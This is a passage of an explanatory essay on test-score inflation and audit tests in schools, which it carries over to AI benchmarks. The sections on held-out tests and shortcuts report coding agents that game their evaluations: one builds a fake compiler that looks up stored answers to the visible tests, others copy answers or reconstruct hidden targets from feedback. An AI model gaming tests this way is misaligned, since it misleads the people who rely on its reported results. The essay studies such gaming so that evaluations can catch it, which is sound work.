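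Scores on the state test also gave a false picture of the gap between white and black pupils, which mattered a great deal to the state. The gap narrowed sharply on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the state test gap was about half the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have prepared more intensively for the state test. They also point out that the test was too easy for some pupils, which would shrink the gap artificially.

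A smaller part of the same study bears on Lindquist's prediction. The researchers gave extra tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 schools in one part of Texas. Schools that did well on the extra science test generally did well on the extra mathematics test too, with a correlation of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the state's mathematics test and the extra one was only 0.02 across schools, but 0.46 across individual pupils. The state test therefore still gave some information about which pupils were better at mathematics, but almost none about which schools were. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from this sample.

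State tests and NAEP can also diverge because they test different things. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with very different testing systems. He also compared the Texas and NAEP exams question by question. Differences in skills and format explained the larger gains on the Texas test among fourth-graders but not among eighth-graders. The fourth-grade result does not rule out inflation, since reallocation and coaching would also produce gains confined to the skills and formats on the state test.

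Texas officials marked the state test, so generous marking by teachers didn't inflate the scores. But teachers did give the test to their own pupils, which allows for another explanation.

### Lake Wobegon and the case for lax security

In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, reported that pupils in every American state were scoring above the national average on commercial elementary-school tests. Commentators called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where "all the children are above average". Publishers had calculated the national average from an earlier group of pupils, so every state could beat it if scores later rose everywhere. This may be part of the explanation. Cannell listed old averages among the possible causes but mostly blamed dishonest educators and poor test security.

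The testing researcher Richard Phelps has defended Cannell's explanation for years. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) attributes the inflated scores to lax security, not high stakes. District staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same test year after year and even do the scoring. All but one of the tests in Cannell's reports carried no official consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Phelps argues that officials inflated the scores because they could take credit for the improvement and nobody was checking.

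*The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (Phelps, 2017) adds that university admission tests and professional licensing exams show no score inflation, despite very high stakes and tight security. Phelps also objects to using NAEP or any other low-stakes test as a check, because pupils who have nothing to gain often don't try. Nobody can repeat the 1991 study, because the district and its tests remain secret.

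This dispute is partly about the meaning of "high stakes", which Phelps reserves for consequences set out in law or regulations. Koretz accepts that the 1991 district had no formal sanctions of the kind common today, but told Barker (2019), in *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, that teachers need only believe that scores are what will matter for them. Under either definition, an official who wants credit for rising scores has a motive to raise them.

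The disagreement over effort is one that evidence can settle, at least in part. If boredom takes the same amount, *u*, off pupils' scores each time they sit a low-stakes test, it drops out when one year is subtracted from another:

(later score − *u*) − (earlier score − *u*) = later score − earlier score

Klein and colleagues argued that falling effort on NAEP could explain Kentucky's reading scores only if pupils' effort had collapsed within two years, by just enough to hide a gain of three-quarters of a standard deviation.

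That reply doesn't cover the 1991 comparison between two tests in the same year, but the researchers had anticipated the problem. A few weeks after the district's own testing, they gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind and nothing at stake. The median mathematics score was 4.8, against 4.9 on the official test. Lack of effort should have lowered the second score, and so should cheating if pupils had learned the answers to particular questions. Koretz and colleagues acknowledge that practice from the first test may have offset some of either effect. The result still suggests that the district's pupils had become good at Test B's kind of question and not merely at the questions on one paper.

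In *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, also thought that score inflation in general came mostly from extensive practice in the test's exact format and little from blatant cheating. This was a judgement, since nobody had measured the share due to each. But surveys show that such practice was common. In one, 68 per cent of teachers in high-stakes districts said they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the school year.

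Phelps replies that drilling pupils at length in a test's format lowers scores by taking time from real teaching, and cites many studies of coaching. Koretz partly agrees. He has written that coaching often wastes time, and he describes the research on it as rudimentary. Neither point applies to reallocation, which raises scores by teaching pupils material that is on the test.

Phelps's secure exams are a weaker counterexample than they look. Phelps says they combine tight security with "ample test form and item rotation", so they are both better guarded and less predictable than the Lake Wobegon tests. Either difference could explain why their scores were not inflated.

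Cheating and teaching to the test together explain the evidence better than either does alone. Phelps is right that a school shouldn't run a test of its own success, and the Texas figures can't rule out some cheating by the teachers who gave the exam. Having outsiders give the exam would stop that cheating, but teachers could still neglect geometry because it rarely comes up.

### Preparing a model for a known benchmark

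AI developers can prepare a model for a benchmark in ways that correspond to all seven kinds:

| Preparation | What a developer or model might do | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | Find a better training method | Real gain |
| Teaching more | Train on more material | Real gain |
| Working harder | Spend more computing power on training | Real gain |
| Reallocation | Favour the benchmark's topics in training | Inflation if neglected topics matter |
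| Alignment | Use the benchmark's specification as the list of training goals | As for reallocation |
| Coaching | Practise its question format, or the style of answer its marker prefers | Mostly inflation |
| Cheating | Train on the test questions, or look up the answers during the test | Inflation |

The harm from reallocation depends on the distance between *t* and *w*. Haupt and colleagues found that this distance was large when they compared the OLMES benchmarks, a set of AI tests, with workers' wishes. Their comparison doesn't show that any developer has shifted its training towards OLMES, but a developer that did could gain many points with little benefit to those workers. Coaching is closest to Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's general worry about familiarity with a benchmark. Measuring such score inflation requires a second test.

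Evidence of cheating is more direct. The agents in *CheatBench* looked up answers during the assignment, so keeping the questions secret until then would not have stopped them. In a school, somebody has to decide to coach or cheat, but a model can learn to do either from training that rewards high scores. Benchmark questions posted on the web can also end up in its training data without anyone intending it.

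## Audit tests that reveal inflated gains

A pupil who has really learned to add fractions can do it on any reasonable fractions test, including one the teacher has never seen. An audit test puts this idea to use. It is a second measure that the producer had no chance or reason to prepare for, like the outside exam that the tutor's pupils took. Subtracting its gain from the gain on the main test gives an estimate of inflation. Dividing that estimate by the gain on the main test gives the share that did not carry over:

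share not carried over = 1 − (audit gain ÷ main gain)

In Kentucky and Texas, researchers estimated score inflation by subtracting the gain on NAEP from the gain on the state test. This estimate is accurate only if the two tests cover the same subject, pupils' effort changes equally on both, and comparable pupils take each test from year to year.

People can disagree about what counts as the same subject. Shortly after No Child Left Behind became law, NAEP's governing board asked a panel whether NAEP should serve as a check on state tests. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests might differ in format and difficulty. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) objects that this confuses the state test with what it is supposed to measure. If a gain disappears when pupils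 must write an answer instead of choosing one, the panel could blame the change of format. Koretz and Béguin would usually treat it as a warning of inflation, since few parents would be satisfied if their children could do mathematics only in multiple-choice form. They are right when format isn't part of the intended outcome, but the audit test must still cover the same content, so a geometry test can't audit an algebra course.

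Low effort on the audit test cancels out only if it is steady from year to year and affects all questions alike. Koretz and Béguin mention a high-school trial in which most students skipped the difficult written questions.

Changes in who takes the test can also mislead, as when weak pupils missed the tutor's final quiz. If schools started leaving weak pupils out of only the audit test, the audit gain would look too large and the estimate of inflation would be too low.

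### New York's missing gains

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* that average scores on New York's eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores during the testing programme's first three years. If both gains are in standard deviations, about 86 per cent of the gain on the state test (1 − 1/7) did not carry over to NAEP.

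This figure is probably too low, because it compares three years of state gains with four years of NAEP gains. If NAEP scores rose evenly, three years' gains would be three-quarters of the total, and the share would be 1 − 0.75/7, or 89 per cent. But some of the gain that didn't appear on NAEP may be real learning that NAEP doesn't test. New York's education commissioner and the head of the state's Board of Regents still said publicly that the state results were misleading, and promised less predictable tests.

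NAEP couldn't show where scores were inflated, because it tests only three grades, not every year, and gives no scores for individual schools. Pupils' later academic results offer another check, since a fourth-grade teacher can hardly coach pupils for university. *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*, a grant page from IES, the US education department's research arm, describes a plan for the New York research that included comparing state test trends with results in high school and college. But those results arrive years too late to inform decisions about this year's teaching.

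### Hiding the audit inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin proposed building the audit into the main test. In what they call a self-monitoring assessment, most questions follow the usual pattern and a few deliberately break it. Pupils answer both kinds on the same day without knowing which are which, so differences in effort and sampling should largely disappear.

The unfamiliar questions are of two broad kinds. Content audit items test important material that the usual questions leave out. Style audit items test familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For example, if every ordinary question on Pythagoras's theorem uses a whole-number triple, a good style item would have an answer such as 7.8 and let pupils use a calculator.

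Audit items added after coaching has begun can miss the inflation that came before them. Test makers put different years' tests on one scale by repeating some questions, called linking items. If more pupils get these right in the second year, the test makers conclude that pupils have improved. But teachers can prepare pupils for linking items too. Suppose coaching alone adds 10 points over two years. In the third year, pupils meet the first audit items and do no better on them than pupils would have done at the start. Because these pupils are already placed 10 points higher on the scale, the test makers rate the audit items as harder than they are and do not detect the earlier inflation.

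Including audit items from the first year provides a baseline from before the coaching began. But the designers then have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have longer to get used to the audit items. One compromise is to calibrate several sets at the start and use a different one each year.

### The New York trials

Koretz and colleagues tried the method on New York's mathematics tests in three grades. They knew that the scores were inflated, so the trials were a test of the audit. They first looked for the stages at which a test becomes narrower than its subject, then chose audit items that escaped the narrowing:

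| How the test narrows | What an audit item can test |
|---|---|
| The state's official standards omit part of the subject | Material that NAEP or Massachusetts includes and New York does not |
| The test repeatedly omits some standards | One of the omitted standards |
| The wording of a standard favours certain skills | A related skill that the wording passes over |
| Questions on a standard resemble one another | Other content within the standard, or the same content presented differently |

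The first kind is the easiest to object to, because New York never asked its teachers to cover that material. Koretz and colleagues therefore identified the results that included it.

In the first trial, a statewide field test of new questions, the researchers placed six audit items in each of several short test forms. In the second, they put up to four in the real tests, in places reserved for trying out questions. Because they added the items late, they couldn't subtract one score from the other, as the audit items might be harder. Instead, they compared groups of pupils. A school gains most by coaching "bubble" pupils, who scored just below the pass mark the year before. If bubble pupils average 70 on ordinary questions and 50 on audit items, while other pupils average 80 and 70, the gaps are 20 and 10 points. Harder audit items should widen both gaps by about the same amount, so the extra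 10 points suggest that bubble pupils' scores are more inflated.

Because of concerns about score inflation, New York had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had not tested before. In the third trial, Koretz and colleagues treated these questions as audit items, which gave them very large samples of pupils and more audit items per pupil than in the other two trials.

The new questions were only one of the four kinds of audit item, though, and the researchers had not chosen them. A question on a new standard can reveal that teachers neglected that standard. But if it looks like the older questions, pupils can still answer it with the tricks that worked on those. Some teachers may also have been teaching the standard all along. Koretz and Béguin note that most standards can appear in many forms, so even a test of every standard would leave most of the relevant material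 untested.

In many of the comparisons across the three trials, the gap between ordinary and audit items varied with bubble status or school poverty, as expected. A number of other comparisons showed no such pattern. In the first two trials each pupil answered very few audit items, and in the field test pupils had little reason to try, so the trials could easily have missed real inflation. They show that a self-monitoring assessment can detect inflation, but they don't yet provide an instrument a state could use to judge a particular school.

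### Held-out tests for coding agents

AI researchers call their nearest equivalent a held-out test, meaning one kept hidden from a system while it works or is trained. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. The measure of inflation is

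gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, so those scores were little help in telling which software worked. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results, and the pieces couldn't pass information to one another.

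A C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, did worse, scoring 97 per cent on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test and looked up the answer. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that scored 53 per cent on the visible tests and 43 per cent on the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because it kept whichever version had the higher visible score.

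Such deliberate exploits were rare. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. If a program handles each feature correctly nine times in ten, and its failures are independent, it will pass 90 per cent of single-feature tests but only 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of tests that need three features at once. That 17-point gap would arise without any gaming. The visible score still overstates how well the software works, which is what a buyer needs to know, but the gap isn't enough to establish the cause.

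Zhao and colleagues found the same thing when they tested Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision. The compiler scored 97.8 per cent on the visible tests and 83.3 per cent on the hidden ones, although its makers had never optimised it for either. It failed mainly by accepting faulty programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Its makers had developed it against more than 900 test programs that checked only whether correct code ran correctly.

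Larger tasks allow more inflation. The gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Working longer on a task can also increase inflation. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues append to the paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible measure was the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden one was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the small program ran faster but training did not. The difference between the success rates on the two measures rose from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

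### Taking away the shortcut

A hidden test may differ from the visible one in difficulty as well as familiarity. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the task and removing the shortcut. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, subtract the score an agent earns without a shortcut from the score it earns with one. They found five cases with a usable comparison, on scales from 0 to 1:

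| Benchmark | Shortcut | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | An empty submission received credit | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that gave away the hidden target | 0.835 |
| A constructed test of causal reasoning | The order of the variables gave away the causes | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent found and copied the source paper | 0.447 |

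In the causal test, an agent had to work out from data which variables influenced which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so the shortcut accounted for 97 per cent of the result. In Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. By the same calculation, matching the paper accounted for 53 per cent of the higher score. The second figure is less secure because nobody assigned runs at random to find the paper.

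These five cases show how large the inflation can be where a shortcut exists, but not how large it is on the average benchmark. Shao and colleagues also had an AI judge examine 2,385 records of agents' work for signs of misleading scores. It found them in 67 per cent of the Frontier Science records and about the same share for AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. The share was no higher than 22 per cent on any other benchmark and zero on several, even though the researchers had picked some of the records because they looked suspicious.

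Contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers in training, is harder to remove. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines its effect as the benchmark score minus the score the model would get if it had never seen the material. Nobody can observe that second score, because training data are too vast to clean with certainty, so Song and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They had one copy of a model pass each question to another copy to answer. In the noisy version, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. Less information shouldn't produce better answers, yet several models scored higher on the damaged questions than on the complete ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the combined fragments triggered the model's memory of the original.

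That may be so, but several rewordings might also clarify a question or restore what a single copy had garbled. The sample was only 100 questions, so a score of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 4.6 points. An unexpected improvement is a good reason to retest a model on newly written questions, but it doesn't measure how much of the original score was inflation.

### Reading the work instead

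An examiner can also read finished code for signs of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that this worked so well that held-out tests added little. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, hid up to ten of the tests for each, and left the others where the agents could read or edit them. A language model then judged the code. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and caught every case of cheating the researchers knew of.

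The hidden tests produced more errors. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these cheated and three used rules of thumb that happened to work on the visible cases, but four were legitimate programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other rule-of-thumb solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

The hidden tests in *EvilGenie* were drawn at random from the same set as the visible ones, so they could expose a memorised answer but not a trick that worked on the whole set. Retesting pupils with the same kind of exam has the same limitation. In 2002, researchers and Chicago school officials retested classrooms, and the results supported a statistical method for detecting cheating, according to Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*. Pupils who had merely practised that kind of exam would have done well both times. *SpecBench*'s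 hidden tests are a better audit because they check something different that the specification also requires.

The judge's success rests on only 12 confirmed cases, in short programs, and the researchers did not manually check everything that passed all their methods. Shao and colleagues' judge, which read longer records, missed 9 of 38 copied solutions. A judge that looks for cheating can also miss other problems. The database with disconnected parts contained no cheating, but it would still have served its users badly.

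### Worn-out audits and unchanged incentives

NAEP works as an audit because teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. If a state paid bonuses for NAEP scores, those scores would soon need an audit too. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody publishes them. A developer that checks each new version of a model against the same hidden test, and keeps the best, gradually fits the model to that test. Agents can do this within a single task. Shao and colleagues report that EdgeBench's makers saw agents reconstruct hidden targets from the feedback they received. They recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents or scoring change.

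An audit also doesn't remove the cause of the inflation. Zhao and colleagues tried to do that by putting the audit questions into the main test, showing agents tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Better tests helped where an agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to, not where it lacked the ability.

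Koretz and Béguin hoped that self-monitoring assessments would discourage bad preparation as well as detect it. If some questions are unfamiliar every year, pupils gain fewer points from being drilled on last year's format. In the effort model, this lowers *k*, the points that a unit of effort on the measure adds to the score. But *k* falls only if the unfamiliar questions count towards the result, and the ones that the researchers placed in New York's tests did not count.

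## When teachers score their own pupils' exams

New York State's high-school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, let researchers study scoring almost separately from the other steps of measurement. Every school gave the same papers, and the state issued the marking instructions. But until 2012, teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own school, though not always pupils they had taught. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. It also examines what happened when the state took the marking away from the schools.

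### What hung on 55 and 65

Pupils took Regents exams in five core subjects, each scored from 0 to 100. A pupil with at least 65 in all five qualified for a Regents diploma. For older cohorts, 55 in all five was enough for a lesser "local diploma", which the state gradually withdrew. A single point could therefore decide whether a pupil graduated. It could also affect the school's official ratings, which depended partly on pass rates.

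Markers had some discretion in scoring essays and other written answers. In English, one extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, enough to turn a 63 into a 67. In mathematics and science, the state required different teachers to re-mark the written answers on papers that scored between 60 and 64, but not on papers that had just passed.

### Counting the missing scores

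With so many pupils, a graph of the scores should form a smooth hump, with about as many pupils on 64 as on 65. The actual graph dipped just below each cutoff and spiked just above it. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Drilling for a predictable test can't explain this, because pupils couldn't aim for exactly 65. Only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores.

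Dee and colleagues measured the hole and the spike with what economists call a bunching method. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out the scores near the cutoffs. They used the curve to estimate how many pupils would have had those scores if nobody had adjusted them, then compared the estimate with the actual numbers.

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 pupils with scores from 60 to 64 and 200 with exactly 65, but the actual counts are 560 and 640. Then there are 440 fewer pupils than predicted just below the pass mark and 440 more exactly on it, so the markers have apparently raised 44 per cent of the papers that should have just failed. In the study's data, the shortfall and the excess were also similar in size, and the researchers averaged them.

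Teachers raised an estimated 43.9 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or 5.7 per cent of all the core exams. No sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero, so the practice was not confined to a few bad schools. But the rate varied from about 24 per cent of near misses at a school near the bottom of the range to about 56 per cent at one near the top.

In mathematics and science, nearly all the extra papers landed on exactly 55 or 65. If teachers had only been correcting mistakes, as the re-scoring rule required, some papers would have moved down as well as up, and some would have overshot the pass mark. New York's tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the scores were distributed smoothly across the cutoffs.

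The method detects only extra points given to lift pupils over a cutoff. If a teacher gave every pupil two extra points, the whole hump would move to the right and stay smooth. The 5.7 per cent is therefore an estimate of one kind of lenient marking, and the total may have been higher.

### Two reforms

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice, using an analysis by some of the same researchers. That May, the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers that had just failed. It later barred teachers from scoring their own pupils' state exams from January 2013. New York City tried out central marking early, and in June 2012 teachers from other schools marked papers for 164 of the 330 high schools in the study. The table gives the share of near misses around 65 that markers raised in each June's exams:

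| Year | Rules | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Re-scoring, marking in the school | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | No re-scoring, marking in the school | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | No re-scoring, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | No re-scoring, central marking everywhere | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The 2010 rates are higher than the earlier average because they cover only the 65 cutoff, which by then was the one that mattered for nearly everybody.

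Manipulation fell by nearly 80 per cent when re-scoring stopped. It is hard to attribute the whole drop to the rule against re-scoring, because newspapers had just reported on the schools. The 2012 results are better evidence, because only one of two groups of schools had switched to central marking. Both groups had seen the same publicity, gave the same exams and faced the same pass mark. The manipulation rate fell by 16.8 percentage points in a year in the centrally marked group and by 0.7 in the other. Central marking therefore removed about 16 points, almost all the manipulation that remained after the first reform. When the remaining schools switched a year later, their rate fell sharply too.

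The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, but officials told Dee and colleagues that they had used no formula to pick them, and pupils at the two groups of schools had similar earlier test scores. It is also unclear which part of the change caused the effect, because the new markers came from outside the school and presumably did not know the pupils either.

No New York school combined central marking with re-scoring of near misses, so the reforms can't show whether outside marking alone would have been enough. English primary schools provide a hint that it would not. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* describes national tests that an outside agency marked without knowing where the cutoffs would fall. Until 2007, markers then looked again at every paper up to three points below a cutoff, but not at those just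 above. The share of pupils above the highest cutoff in English was about three percentage points larger than a smooth curve would predict. The excess fell to less than one percentage point in 2008, after the re-marking ended.

Re-marking can inflate the pass rate even when teachers are honest. Suppose an honest second look moves 30 papers in every 100 up a point and 30 down. If teachers re-mark 100 papers that fell one point short of passing, 30 of them become passes. Nobody re-marks the papers that only just passed, though 30 in every 100 of those would become fails. Outside markers need a rule that treats papers just above and just below the pass mark the same way.

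### Kindness as a motive

It would be natural to suspect that New York's schools were protecting their ratings. Dee and colleagues tested this in several ways, and the explanation failed each time:

| Comparison | Share of near misses raised |
|---|---|
| Before the school rating systems, and after | 60.0%, then 42.4% |
| Schools that had missed their federal targets, and schools that had met them | 44.1% and 43.8% |
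| Schools the city graded D or F, and schools it graded A or B | 43.4% and 42.1% |
| Schools in a bonus scheme, and schools outside it | 41.3% and 44.2% |

The bonus scheme was a randomised experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Schools eligible for the bonus raised slightly fewer scores than the others.

The habits of particular groups of teachers explained more. Suppose that in 2004–2006 the English markers at one school raised 10 percentage points more of their near misses than those at another. The estimates imply a gap of about 9 points in 2007–2009 if all the teachers stayed, and less than 1 point if they all left.

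The researchers ruled out the institutional incentives they could test and concluded that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Dee told Andrews the motive was "altruistic". This is an inference, since the researchers had no data on individual markers and could not ask them their reasons. Manipulation at 55 did fade as that score stopped counting towards a diploma, which fits this explanation.

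Among pupils who had just missed a cutoff, teachers were less likely to give the extra points to those with many absences or a record of bad behaviour. They were also less likely to give them to black and Hispanic pupils, although these pupils had more scores raised overall because more of them were close to a cutoff.

The teachers' good intentions did not keep the scores accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weaker incentives would probably have done little, because the teachers' generosity did not depend on bonuses or ratings. It stopped when someone other than the pupils' own teachers marked the exams. An AI tutor trained to encourage its pupils might mark just as generously, even if its developer gained nothing from high scores.

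### Who gained and who lost

Dee and colleagues also used the end of manipulation to estimate how it had affected pupils. They compared how graduation and course-taking changed after the reforms for pupils with scores around 65 and for pupils who had scored safely above. Having a score raised increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It reduced the chance of taking the courses and exams required for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

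The researchers' estimates can be put in terms of 100 pupils who failed an exam only because nobody raised their scores any more:

- About 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma.
- About 23 never passed, but would not have graduated anyway.
- About 17 never passed and did not graduate, though a raised score would have got them through.
- About 10 passed later and went on to the advanced requirements, which they would not have done with a raised score.

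On this count, more pupils gained from inflated scores than lost. The practice produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year across New York City. In Sweden, Diamond and Persson found that an inflated test score led to between six months and a year of extra education. But Dee and colleagues, who discuss that study, also cite work that found pupils from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out later.

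A teacher who raised a 64 could fairly point to those 17 pupils. They are a strong argument against a pass mark that keeps such pupils from graduating, but a weak one for letting schools mark their own exams. The raised score let a pupil graduate without showing that the pupil knew the subject. Pupils whose scores teachers had raised were much less likely to retake the exam, and 14 percentage points less likely to reach 75 within two years. Whether a pupil got the help also depended on the school and the markers. The state could have lowered the pass mark to 60, which would have helped every near miss equally and let employers and colleges know what a pass meant.

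New York instead ended the hidden help without replacing it, and the more accurate scores left some pupils worse off. The study also does not establish how ending the practice affected the diploma's value to its other holders.

### Chicago, Italy and Romania

In Chicago, some teachers or administrators altered pupils' answer sheets for less generous reasons. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils had given identical blocks of answers. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Unlike the inflation in New York, this cheating responded to incentives. It rose sharply in classrooms with many weak pupils after Chicago raised the stakes in 1996.

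*Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (NBER, 2003) describes a closely supervised retest of 117 Chicago classrooms in 2002. Scores fell by more than a full school year in the classrooms suspected of cheating. Classrooms with equally striking gains but normal answer patterns kept their gains in reading. A suspiciously good result may therefore be real, and a retest can confirm it.

Some Italian primary school teachers seem to have manipulated national test results out of laziness. Teachers marked the tests and copied the answers onto machine-readable forms for no extra pay, and almost nothing depended on the scores. *In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2016) found signs of manipulation in about 5 per cent of classes nationally but around 12 per cent in the south. Some teachers apparently filled in whole forms without looking at what the pupils had written. Outside monitors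 sent by the testing agency to randomly chosen schools cut the rate of manipulation by about 3 percentage points nationally and about 6 in the south.

The false scores made southern pupils in small classes appear to do better, which could have led to money being wasted on extra teachers. Angrist and colleagues found that manipulation explained the whole advantage. Manipulation was more common in small classes, probably because one teacher did the copying alone, whereas colleagues shared the work in larger ones.

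In Romania the problem was bribery. In 2011 the government threatened to prosecute corrupt teachers and put cameras in the exam halls of about half the counties. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, in *Fighting Corruption in Education*, found that the cameras reduced a pupil's chance of passing the school-leaving exam by 9.5 percentage points, on top of any effect of the threats. They had expected less corruption to help poor pupils, but the gap between poor and better-off pupils widened. One possible reason is that the cameras stopped the cheaper kind of bribe, in which a whole class paid the supervisors to look away. Richer families could still bribe a marker privately after the exam.

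## When the maker of a program designs its test

Outsiders wrote New York's Regents exams, and local teachers marked them. In trials of teaching products, researchers decide by lottery which pupils use the product, and a computer may mark the answers, but the product's makers often write the questions. That gives the makers control over one step, the choice of what to measure. Hundreds of such trials show how much that choice can affect the results.

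### Effect sizes

Each trial has its own test, so researchers convert the results into effect sizes. Kraft (2020) gives the basic formula:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If pupils who use a tutor average 74, pupils who don't average 70, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 0.2. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education service that reviews research on teaching, considers an effect size of 0.25 or more large enough to matter.

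A fair lottery makes the two groups alike at the start, and subtracting one group's result from the other's removes whatever both would have learned anyway. Neither step corrects for a test that suits one group better.

### Teaching Latin and testing Latin

Slavin and Madden, in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (2011), call a test "treatment-inherent" if it covers content that only the treated group studied. Suppose a school teaches Latin to improve pupils' English vocabulary, and a trial finds an effect size of 2.0 on a Latin test and zero on an English vocabulary test. The Latin result is accurate, but it shows only that pupils who study Latin know more of it than pupils who don't. A reviewer who averaged the two results would credit the lessons with an effect size of 1.0, even though they didn't improve English vocabulary.

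Whether a test is treatment-inherent depends on the comparison group as well as the questions. The software Daisy Quest taught young children to notice the separate sounds in words. In one study, its users did much better on tests of this skill than children who had used unrelated software (effect size 0.85), but worse than children who had learned the same content from a teacher (effect size −0.46).

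An outside author therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test. A standard algebra exam is treatment-inherent if the comparison group hasn't started algebra. But Slavin and Madden accept a developer's own test if both groups studied the same content and differed only in how they learned it. They make an exception if the product also gave its users long practice in an unusual way of answering.

They applied these rules to studies that the Clearinghouse had accepted by February 2008. In five mathematics studies with both kinds of test, the average effect was 0.43 on treatment-inherent tests and −0.03 on the others. In five reading studies, the averages were 0.52 and 0.06. The reading comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat because it includes Daisy Quest's −0.46, which was measured on the same test with a different comparison group. Without that study, the gap shrinks from 0.46 to about 0.30.

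The Clearinghouse averaged both kinds of result into its ratings. Saxon Math, a mathematics course, received the highest rating for middle schools because of one randomised study, which found an effect of 0.65 on a test designed to match the course. Studies with conventional tests had found effects near zero. The Clearinghouse's leaders replied that tests match teaching to varying degrees, so nobody can draw a clear line between fair and unfair ones. There are certainly borderline cases, but that is a reason to report the two kinds of result side by side instead of averaging them.

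### Two to three times the effect

Marta Pellegrini, a researcher at the University of Florence, later compared results across every reading and mathematics study that the Clearinghouse had accepted. As Slavin reported in HuffPost, the average effect was 0.52 on tests by researchers or developers and 0.19 on independent tests. The Clearinghouse's threshold for an effect that matters is 0.25, which the average product would meet on its maker's test but not on an independent one.

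Those averages come partly from different studies, which may differ in other ways. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* summarises a review of 645 studies in which effects were roughly twice as large on experimenter-made tests as on independent ones, and about twice as large in small trials as in large ones. If researchers who write their own tests also tend to run small trials, part of the difference in a simple comparison of tests will be due to trial size.

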